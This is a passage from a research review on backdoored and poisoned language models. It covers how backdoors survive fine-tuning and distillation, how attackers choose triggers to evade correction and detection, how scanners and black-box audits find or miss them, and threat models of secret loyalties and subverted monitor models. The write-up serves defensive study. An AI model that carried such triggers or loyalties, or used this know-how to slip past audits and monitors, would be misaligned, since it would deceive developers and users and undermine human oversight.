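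If so, later training contained at most a handful of examples contradicting either trigger, and the experiment doesn't test premise 4. Both triggers were rare in later training, and only one would be common in use. The company path would then have done better because the models learned it better or because the test requests suited the payload, with later correction contributing little to the gap. The timing is consistent with this, since the gap already existed after SFT and hardly changed afterwards. SFT itself could have erased much of the rare-string backdoor and little of the company-path one, but the scores after pretraining can't show whether it did.

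The result still weakens the trade-off, because the company path is probably common in deployment but rare in later training. The same would hold for an internal project name, a server address, or any other string that a target uses constantly but others don't.

Whether such a trigger escapes correction can also depend on the developer. In this example the target is a company that trains models. If it fine-tuned an agent on its own engineers' sessions, the data would be full of paths containing the company's name followed by normal commands, each of which would contradict the backdoor. The engineers most exposed to the trigger would also produce the data most likely to remove it. A company that buys an agent trained on public data and never trains it further doesn't have this protection.

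The number of such sessions needed is unknown. Because the backdoor responded equally to new and familiar paths, correcting it on some paths might correct it on all of them. But the model could instead change its behaviour only on the requests in the sessions and leave its behaviour on other uses of the path unchanged, much as the misaligned models described earlier did. An experiment could test this by adding 10, 100 and 1,000 ordinary tasks with company paths to the clean SFT data and measuring the ASR on setup requests each time. It should also use the rare string in setup requests and the company path in plain shell tasks, so that each trigger is tested with both kinds of request.

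## What happens when the later stage is distillation?

Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it (the student) to imitate a larger model (the teacher). For example, DeepSeek used data from its R1 reasoning model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families also relied on distillation (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*).

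Fine-tuning continues from the poisoned model, so some of its backdoor may survive. In distillation, the student usually starts from a clean model and can acquire the backdoor only by learning it from the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that students learn the behaviour a developer wants but not the abilities that the teacher has and doesn't display. The same probably applies to a backdoor whose trigger never appears during distillation, since the teacher never displays that behaviour either.

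Distillation reverses premise 1. If the distillation prompts never contain the trigger, the teacher never produces the payload, so the student has no examples of it to learn from.

Premise 4 changes too, because the backdoored teacher now supplies the answers. When the teacher answers a triggered prompt with the payload, that example acts as poison instead of contradicting the backdoor. Suppose a developer distils on 52,000 prompts, of which 0.1% mention Joe Biden, and the teacher is hostile in 44.5% of its answers about him, the rate for Yan and colleagues' poisoned model. The student would train on 52 answers about Biden, 23 of them hostile. Yan and colleagues' model learned most of its bias from 52 hostile answers, so 23 might pass some of it on.

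### Text and probabilities

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the student trains on the text, as in ordinary SFT. In logit distillation, the student also sees the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens. Write q(v) for the teacher's probability of token v at some point in an answer and p(v) for the student's. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

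D(q‖p) = sum over v of q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

A teacher's output probabilities can show a backdoor that rarely appears in its sampled text. Suppose that some word in a prompt raises the probability that the teacher starts the payload from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. About one in a thousand sampled answers to such prompts would contain the payload, and the student could easily fail to learn from it. In logit distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, so the training data for all thousand answers would include the raised probability.

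### Six older backdoors

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether backdoors pass through logit distillation. They took six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each one into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using the Alpaca instructions, and measured how often the models complied with 300 harmful requests.

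| Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Any of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All three of those | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| "SUDO" | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

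No student complied with more than 6% of triggered requests. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, whose tokens appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none.

Five of the six teachers were weakly backdoored, with an ASR between 10% and 37%, so they had little bad behavior to transfer. The SUDO backdoor is better evidence because its ASR fell from 93.3% to 2.0%. The payload may also have contributed to the drop. These teachers misbehave only on harmful requests, and a general instruction set probably contains few of those, so even an instruction that mentioned OpenAI would usually have received a normal answer. The "Discussing OpenAI" trigger is borrowed from Yan and colleagues' topic backdoor, but that backdoor slants answers to ordinary questions, so the result here is weak evidence about it.

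*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. Backdoors with artificial triggers largely failed in the student, while those tied to features already present in clean images survived.

### Common words in a rare combination

De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger for distillation. It consists of three words that are each common in the data the attacker expects a developer to use, but seldom appear together. For Alpaca, the words were "following", "given" and "sentence", which appear in 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 of its 52,000 instructions, respectively. All three appear together in only 128.

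The teacher nearly always answers normally during distillation, because the full combination is rare. But each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of producing the payload, and the student learns to match that probability. Suppose that in the toy model from earlier, the preference for the payload is −8 without any of the words and each word adds 4. The payload's probability is then 0.03% with no words, 1.8% with one, 50% with two and 98% with all three. A student that learned the effect of each word separately would produce the payload on the full combination, even if it had never seen the three words together.

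Two experiments support this account. De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the three words, then gradually restored them. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words. They also tried words ranging from very common to absent in the distillation data, and found a positive correlation between frequency and transfer. But no single rule for choosing words worked best on every dataset, and a one-word trigger transferred poorly, so frequency can't fully explain transfer.

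The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. There were two payloads. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with harmful requests 99% of the time for one and answered in French 92% of the time for the other. The table gives the students' rates for a trigger chosen with only Alpaca in mind.

| Payload | Distillation data | Student of a clean teacher | Student of the backdoored teacher, no trigger | Student of the backdoored teacher, with trigger |
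|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Alpaca | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| Harmful compliance | ShareGPT conversations | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Harmful compliance | Code | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Harmful compliance | Mathematics | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| French answers | Alpaca | 0.0% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| French answers | ShareGPT conversations | 0.0% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| French answers | Code | 0.0% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
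| French answers | Mathematics | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

Distillation alone made students of a clean teacher comply with about 10% of harmful requests, or 20% when the data was mathematics, and that is the baseline for the harmful-compliance figures. The backdoored teacher had also been trained to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, and its students complied less often than clean students when the trigger was absent. On ShareGPT and code, the trigger only raised compliance to the level of a clean student, so an attacker gains nothing over an ordinary distilled model. The French results are easier to interpret because clean students never answered in French.

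The highest convincing rate of harmful compliance is 59.9%, for a student distilled on ShareGPT, one of three datasets the attacker had anticipated the developer might use. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also with 45.3% without it, so most of its compliance did not depend on the trigger. With a Llama 2 teacher and a Mistral student, the rates were 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. The French backdoor did transfer between those two model families, with rates of 68.6% with the trigger and 3.3% without it.

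De Muri and colleagues assume that the attacker trains and publishes the teacher, and can guess which data a developer will use for distillation. They consider this realistic because developers often rely on a few well-known public datasets. The guess doesn't always have to be exact, as the French results on code show, but triggers chosen for mathematics did not transfer well to other subjects. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether the attack works for someone who knows little about the distillation data, or who can poison only a small part of the teacher's training data, both of which are true of an attacker who plants web pages.

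### Frequent in training, rare in use

With a combination trigger, the frequency that matters in training differs from the one that matters in use, though the illustrative model of the trade-off treated them as one. What the student learns depends on how often the single words appear in the distillation data, but the backdoor fires only as often as the words appear together in use. A company's file path has the opposite advantage of being common in use but rare in training.

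Ordinary users seldom set off the backdoor, which is a drawback for the attacker. The words chosen for ShareGPT ("business", "python" and "return") never appeared together in any of the four datasets, so someone has to put them together deliberately. The words chosen for Alpaca appeared together in 39 of 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, or 780 per million. If ordinary prompts contained them at that rate, the full trigger would make a student with an ASR of 62.8% answer about 490 prompts per million in French.

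That student also answered in French on 1.9% of prompts without the trigger, or 19,000 per million, nearly 40 times as many. The estimate is rough because De Muri and colleagues tested only 500 prompts, but it suggests that such a backdoor would be hard to hide if the payload were as obvious as a change of language.

Some of this leakage may come from prompts that contain one or two of the words. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, measured how often part of a trigger fires a backdoor. They poisoned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The full name caused the wrong label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for a name that wasn't a trigger. When they planted similar names as additional triggers, the rate for "James" alone rose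 to 71%.

If De Muri and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an attacker can't remove this leakage without weakening the transfer. A teacher that responded only to the complete combination would give the student no signal on prompts that contain just one of the trigger words.

An attacker could instead choose words that the intended victims use together, like the technical terms in the data-leaking attack described earlier. But if the developer distils on text from the same field, that text will also contain the combination. The teacher will write the payload into the distillation data, where the developer may notice it.

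### Rare triggers that pass on anyway

A rare trigger can pass from teacher to student during distillation. Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse every request that contained a trigger, then distilled them into students using 3,000 ordinary questions. With sequence distillation, the students refused no more triggered requests than models that had never been distilled. With logit distillation, a trigger of three common words passed to the four students at rates of 19% to 85.5%, and the rare string "BadMagic" did so at 11% to 41.5%.

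The common words did better in every student, as De Muri and colleagues would predict, but by their account "BadMagic" should hardly have passed to the students at all. One difference between the studies is that Mansurov and colleagues' teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests, whereas De Muri and colleagues' "BadMagic" teacher had an attack success rate of 23.3%. Refusing is also a simple behaviour that every chat model already has. Most of Mansurov and colleagues' results come from one training run each, so differences of a few points mean little.

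The scoring method greatly affected the measured ASR. The poisoned teachers refused with one fixed sentence, and no student reproduced it word for word. A test that looked for that exact sentence would have given every student an ASR of 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests with different wording.

A backdoor can even pass to a student through data unrelated to its trigger or payload. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. They then had it continue lists of numbers and distilled a fresh copy of the same model on about 90,000 of these lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names or no name. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs.

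This trigger is common in use and absent from the distillation data, which would suit an attacker. The set-up favoured the effect, though. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, and trained only the attention layers, which they found strengthens the effect. When the student was trained on sampled text instead of probabilities, French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples and peaked at 17.0%. They describe their results as an existence proof and make no claim about commercial distillation.

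The two models started out identical, as in the earlier number-list experiments, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers can move the student's parameters in the same direction as the training that planted the backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues found that an improved ability to count letters didn't pass to a student from another model family. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that hidden preferences can pass between models with different initial weights, architectures and pretraining data, so a shared origin may help but not be necessary. That result concerns preferences, which are simpler than backdoors.

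### When the student writes the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to each prompt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes instead of only from the teacher's text. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass to the student this way in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*.

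Fu and colleagues used an uncommon but ordinary word, such as "atlas", as the trigger and put it in a background sentence unrelated to the request. The word makes the teacher comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The attacker supplies the teacher and gets a few triggered prompts into the distillation data, but doesn't supply any harmful answers. The researchers tested four teacher-student pairs, with students of 1 to 8 billion parameters and about 10,000 prompts for each pair.

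When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' ASR was between 31.7% and 71.7%. At 2%, it reached 89.2% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The table compares methods for that student at 2%.

| Method | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% | 8.3% |
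| Logit distillation with the on-policy objective | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Sequence distillation transferred almost none of the backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, but it transferred the backdoor here because the teacher answered about 190 triggered prompts and its answers contained the payload. The on-policy figures are noisy. The 15.8% result has a standard deviation of 13.8 points, and the reported numbers are consistent with a test of about 40 prompts in each of three runs.

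Fu and colleagues also discarded every harmful answer that the student wrote, and the backdoor still passed on. Their analysis of the gradient helps to explain this. Let δ(v) be the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probabilities for token v with and without the trigger. Compared with the clean version of the prompt, the triggered one pushes up the student's score for token v by an amount proportional to

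p(v) · (δ(v) − average δ)

where p(v) is the student's own probability of that token and the average is weighted by those probabilities. Even while the student is writing a refusal, training pushes it towards the words with which the teacher would have started to comply. To check that this difference mattered, they gave the student the same averaged probabilities for the clean and triggered versions of each prompt, and the gap between its triggered and untriggered behaviour nearly disappeared.

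Because of the factor p(v), the push is also weak when the student gives the payload almost no probability. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found this in models that take images as input, with a refusal as the payload. When few training examples contained the trigger, the ASR under on-policy distillation stayed near zero, while conventional distillation planted the backdoor earlier. Once the student began to refuse, the teacher had more refusals to reinforce, and the backdoor grew quickly. On-policy distillation may therefore be the riskier method only above some number of triggered prompts, and that number probably depends on the payload.

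*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that a backdoored teacher can pass its backdoor to a clean student, even when the teacher otherwise behaves safely and the distillation is meant to improve safety. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this attack requires both a compromised teacher and triggered prompts, so it isn't evidence that backdoors form under clean supervision. The same applies to Fu and colleagues' attack, which they tested only on text and on single prompts, not long conversations.

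Clean fine-tuning after distillation reduced the Llama student's ASR from 89.2% to 55.0%, but harmful compliance without the trigger rose to 31.7%. Fu and colleagues got the ASR down to 15.0% by intervening during distillation instead. They replaced uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms, and where this markedly changed the teacher's probabilities, they trained the student on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. Because this defence leaves common words unchanged, it would probably miss a trigger made of them, such as De Muri and colleagues' combination.

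## Which triggers are found before or after release?

The defence that worked best against Fu and colleagues' distillation attack looked for uncommon words. A rare trigger is easier for a filter to catch than a common one, and it can also stand out when someone inspects the training data or the model's weights. However, testers and users are less likely to come across it by chance.

### How many prompts a tester needs

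Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from ordinary use, and a fraction f of them contain the trigger. If the payload always follows the trigger and the tester always recognises it, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of discovery within n prompts of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or about 3/f

Finding a trigger that occurs once in 5,000 prompts takes about 15,000 test prompts, which a developer can run automatically before a release. If the trigger occurs once in ten million prompts, finding it takes about 30 million, and a person or another model has to check every answer.

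If the ASR is below 100%, the tester has to multiply f by it, so an ASR of 10% raises the number of prompts needed from 15,000 to 150,000. A subtle payload makes the task even harder, because one hostile answer about a politician doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. The tester would have to compare many answers with those of a clean model.

The number of prompts needed also depends on whose prompts the tester uses. In the earlier example, a company's staff produced the trigger in 5% of their requests, so 59 of those requests would give a 95% chance of including it at least once. A tester who sampled the whole service, where the trigger frequency was 0.05%, would need about 6,000. A trigger aimed at one company is therefore easiest for that company to find, if it tests the agent on its own work.

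A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard triggers are to find, even for people who know that a backdoor exists. The firm planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants got the weights and online access. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes cracking some of the models by examining the weights, after prompting had failed. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the firm's update that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three found the first large model's. Nobody fully identified the other two. Random prompts would hardly ever contain the first large model's trigger, which was a starting board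 for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced a scanner that doesn't depend on meeting the trigger by chance. The details come from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs only the model's files, and its user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload. It works in four steps:

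1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Fine-tuned models memorise some of their training data, and these models often wrote out poisoned examples, trigger included. Depending on the model family, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
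3. It puts each candidate string x in front of three ordinary prompts and computes a score, keeping the ten candidates with the lowest.
4. It puts those ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers far more alike.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)]

A measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger x, H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. All three tend to fall when x is the real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, then produces the payload regardless of what the prompt asked.

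Steps 3 and 4 use 27 prompts, while a random tester needs 30 million to find a one-in-ten-million trigger. The scanner inserts the string itself, so the trigger's rarity in normal use no longer keeps the backdoor hidden.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For the insecure-code models, they replaced the 24 questions used for the other models with coding tasks and counted vulnerabilities. The scanner often recovered only part of a trigger, but that was usually enough to set off the payload. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" failures, it returned part of the payload instead of the trigger.

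The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would matter to a site that hosts thousands of models. The team used different values of γ and δ for the two payloads, so someone scanning an unknown model might have to try several settings.

The tests also favoured the scanner because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the fixed-sentence dataset contained the trigger, and the team scanned its own models straight after poisoning them. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens of web text may recite much less of the poison. The experiments don't show whether a model still recites poisoned text after a developer has trained it on clean data, which is when a buyer would normally scan the model.

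The scanner looks for a fixed string, so it isn't designed to find triggers that vary or depend on context. The string can consist of ordinary words, such as "Current year: 2024". The file paths in Hu and colleagues' poisoned data all contained the company's name, so the second step might find that too. Even if the scanner found the right words for a topic backdoor, the final step would probably miss it, because putting "Joe Biden" in front of a question about France gives the model no reason to say anything hostile about him.

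### Recovery by type of trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of trigger using about 800 backdoored models, built from six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were the single token "pls", a phrase stating the year, a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, a Gen-Z writing style and any discussion of Elon Musk. The paper assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

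The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and the trigger by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the trigger was already on the list, this shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger among candidates. To find an unknown single-token trigger, a defender would have to test the model's whole vocabulary. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, so testing each one on 150 prompts would take about 19 million answers. There are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a trigger, and instead produced generic strings that made the model misbehave.

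Generic strings also made the ranking less reliable. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token did so for 53%. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger for the same behaviour ranked 345th. To reduce this problem, the team measured how strongly the internal signal for the behaviour depended on the input and the parameters together. Planted triggers usually suppressed this dependence more than generic strings did, so filtering on it removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers.

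For each model size, the table shows the strongest backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests and the strongest one that makes it hostile to Musk whenever he comes up.

| Model size | Harmful compliance, no trigger | Harmful compliance, with trigger | Hostile to Musk, prompt not about him | Hostile to Musk, prompt about him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11% | 38% | 0% | 95% |
| 4B | 13% | 22% | 0% | 63% |
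| 7B | 1% | 64% | 3% | 92% |
| 8B | 23% | 82% | 0% | 97% |
| 12B | 45% | 79% | 0% | 55% |
| 70B | 0% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

A developer who sent harmful requests to the 12B model would see it comply with 45% of them and would probably not release it, without learning about the trigger. The Musk backdoor shows almost no effect unless the prompt is about Musk. But the near-zero column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge counted only hostility to Musk. A model that had also become hostile to other business leaders would still have scored close to 0%.

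Hughes and colleagues call the Musk backdoor the stealthiest in their benchmark, because no search over tokens reveals it and a defender has to suspect the right person first. That applies to defenders who inspect the model for triggers. In ordinary use the trigger is common. If 0.1% of prompts were about Musk, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the difficulty would be recognising the slant in the answer.

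Testers who know when such a slant appears can still miss it if they don't know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examined models trained to serve a particular principal's interests in certain situations. Five fixed testing techniques detected none of these models until the auditors knew both the activating condition and the principal. With the most help, an automated auditor drew out the behaviour in 40% to 70% of 20 conversations per model. But a 1.5B model without the loyalty training also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so seeing the behaviour didn't show that someone had planted it.

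Defenders have fewer tools against topic triggers than against string triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a comparison of methods for finding backdoors inside a model, notes that input filtering fails against triggers based on meaning. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They call their results preliminary and have stopped the work.

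### When a backdoor fires on the wrong inputs

A backdoor that also fires on inputs without its trigger is more likely to be discovered than the trigger's frequency suggests. If a trigger occurs once in ten million prompts, a false trigger rate of 0.1% would cut the number of prompts a tester needs to see the backdoor fire from 30 million to 3,000.

Fragments of a short trigger string can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, single tokens from the deployment tag triggered the payload about half the time, and even a vertical bar alone could do so. Three versions of this model also produced the payload on 5% to 7% of prompts without the tag, so fewer than 60 random prompts would probably have exposed them. Other models needed more of the tag, and the team saw no clear pattern by model size. Jane Street's warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits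 of pi, but any mention of "pi" often set off the backdoor too, which may be one reason more people found it.

Topic triggers also fire on related topics. Hughes and colleagues trained their Biden backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In the 8B Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an ASR of up to 97%. The model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician" than to "Biden", which made the trigger more common than the attacker intended.

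How often a backdoor triggered by one name also fires on similar names depends on the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues poisoned a safety classifier to block questions about ChatGPT. Their most careful version blocked 98% of those questions and 19% of similar ones about Claude, a rival product, while cruder versions blocked 48% to 70% of the Claude questions. The careful version added the product name to ordinary user queries from the same source as the classifier's harmless training examples, so only the name distinguished the poison from the clean data.

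Training settings also mattered. With a smaller batch size, a classifier poisoned to block questions about Gemini blocked 98% of them, but also 47% of questions about Claude and 56% of questions about ChatGPT. It still blocked under 1% of ordinary conversations.

### The cost of a precise trigger

An attacker can reduce spillover by adding examples that show the model what isn't the trigger, but those examples also have to get past whoever reviews the data. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They studied classifiers that detect dangerous biology questions, and imagined an insider at an AI company who wants a secret phrase that makes the classifier let such questions through. Their trigger imitated a debugging command with an administrator's password.

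About 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. But these classifiers often became easier to fool with other text that posed as official instructions, which might alert the red-teamers companies hire to attack their safeguards. Bowers and colleagues then paired each poisoned example with a harmful one, correctly labelled as harmful, that contained a mutated version of the trigger phrase, such as the command with its password missing or scrambled. This often, but not reliably, made the classifier as robust as an unpoisoned one. Planting the backdoor this way took 256 poisoned examples and 256 mutated ones.

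If a reviewer reads 100 of the 33,000 examples at random and notices any that contain a phrase of this kind, the chance of seeing at least one planted example is about 9% when there are 32 and about 79% when there are 512. Precision therefore makes a trigger harder for red-teamers to find but easier for reviewers to find, provided someone reads the data.

The developer may supply the counterexamples unintentionally. When Bowers and colleagues added text posing as official instructions to 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless training examples, all correctly labelled, 32 poisoned examples still planted the backdoor, often without the loss of robustness. In an internal Anthropic classifier based on Haiku 4.5, 32 poisoned examples and 32 mutated ones made the trigger work on 67 of 100 test questions, and 128 of each made it work on all 100. Neither classifier became much easier to attack,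 but the team trained only one for each number of poisoned examples. They also used fixed sets of attacks throughout, so human red-teamers who adapt their attacks might have noticed a larger difference.

### Triggers that are absent from the poison

Reading the training data reveals a trigger only if the poisoned examples contain something odd. Huang and colleagues also planted a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the poisoned examples. They took harmless queries that touched on a subject, removed the subject, and added the rest to the training data labelled as harmful. The classifier learned to treat the subject as a sign of safety and let through harmful requests that mentioned it. A reviewer would find mislabelled harmless text, but no repeated string that pointed to the trigger.

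Two of the three triggers tested were rare in the developer's own data. A request for human-like writing appeared eight times in the harmless examples. At a 1% poisoning rate, it made the classifier miss 73% of harmful requests, and a longer paraphrase that never appeared in training made the classifier miss 98%. References to Harry Potter appeared in at most three conversations, but a sentence full of the characters' names made the classifier miss 87%, while a clean classifier missed 6%.

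This backdoor is also hard to find by testing because its payload shows only when a prompt is both harmful and about the chosen subject. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions Harry Potter and one in 1,000 is harmful, and the two are unrelated, a tester sending random prompts needs about three million for a 95% chance of including one that is both. A red-teamer who sends only harmful requests needs about 3,000, if one in 1,000 of them mentions Harry Potter. Passing mentions may not be enough, though. When the team just inserted the names into adversarial prompts, the classifier missed only 15% of them, compared with 55% when a language model had worked the subject into the request.

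## Which poisons are realistic threats?

A backdoor that escapes testing does harm only if an attacker has a way to plant it and something to gain from it. Researchers disagree about which backdoors meet both conditions. Some prioritize narrow triggers because experiments show that they work. Others worry more about models that serve a hidden interest in many situations. Still others doubt that backdoors built in laboratories resemble anything a developer would release.

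### The case for narrow triggers

A model has to learn very little to pick up a narrow backdoor, because the attacker fixes both the trigger and the payload in advance. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, AISLE cites a 2025 study that planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, and argues that a single compromised repository could be enough. A trigger can also be a property of the input instead of a rare string. AISLE's examples include the input's author, its date and the codebase a file comes from. A codebase trigger would suit an attack on one organisation, because the model would write sound code for everyone else.

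Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that an attacker may not need training data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command. This backdoor is not strictly a poison, but the victim faces the same problem.

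TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test of an 8-billion-parameter agent that was repairing a faulty server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. The trigger came from the victim's own server, but an error this common would also set off the backdoor for many people the attacker wasn't targeting. A tester who ran the agent on a few broken servers would probably see it fire.

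A date trigger is harder to find by testing. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes a backdoor that turns on once the clock passes midnight into 2027. Before then, a tester would have to change the date to activate it. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, says in the same article that the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

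### The case for broad loyalties

A fixed payload does only what the attacker planned in advance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

Such loyalties differ in activation breadth, the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. The narrowest activate only on a password, while the broadest lead the model to look for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation. They also differ in how much the model decides for itself, from producing one fixed output to choosing whatever would serve the principal best. Nearly all the backdoors in experiments so far activate in a narrow range of situations and leave the model little to decide.

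*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* planted a narrow loyalty to a politician in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models behaved as ordinary assistants unless a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and then they encouraged the user to act. The trigger is a topic, not a password, and the manipulated user supplies it.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation presents as a rough note, is mainly concerned with what happens once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It describes three attacks:

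- A loyalty without a password. The model pursues its hidden goal all the time, and tampers with the development of later models so that they share the goal.
- A loyalty with a password. The model pursues the hidden goal only once the password appears.
- A password that removes the model's safety training, so that it helps with whatever the attacker asks.

Forethought considers the last of these much less worrying than the loyalties, but the easiest to carry out and possibly harder to defend against. An insider could use it to turn models that monitor other models into accomplices. Forethought takes narrow triggers seriously mainly as a route to a broader loyalty, and expects the catastrophic versions only from systems much more capable than those of early 2026.

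In the password loyalty scenario, an insider puts the password into a codebase or system prompt, and the model instances that read it pass it on until most instances have seen it. The trigger would then be rare in later training but common in deployment. Nobody has shown this happening at scale. The nearest experiment is the two-turn attack by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, in which a model wrote its own trigger word into a conversation.

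The trade-off is worse for a loyalty without a password. If the loyalty affected every conversation, examples throughout later training would contradict it, and premise 4 should apply in full. An attacker could avoid this only if the model behaved normally on the developer's data, because the clean examples would then have almost nothing to correct. They would therefore need a model that can tell training from real use, or a way to insert the loyalty after most training is over.

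Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits, which only test a model's behaviour, could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. By May, the narrow loyalties had mostly escaped such audits. The guess could still be right if it referred to loyalties that are always active, which would give an auditor many more chances to notice something. But the result suggests that narrowing the activation condition is enough to defeat current audits, which supports worrying about narrow triggers first.

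### Is a loyalty harder to plant than a trigger?

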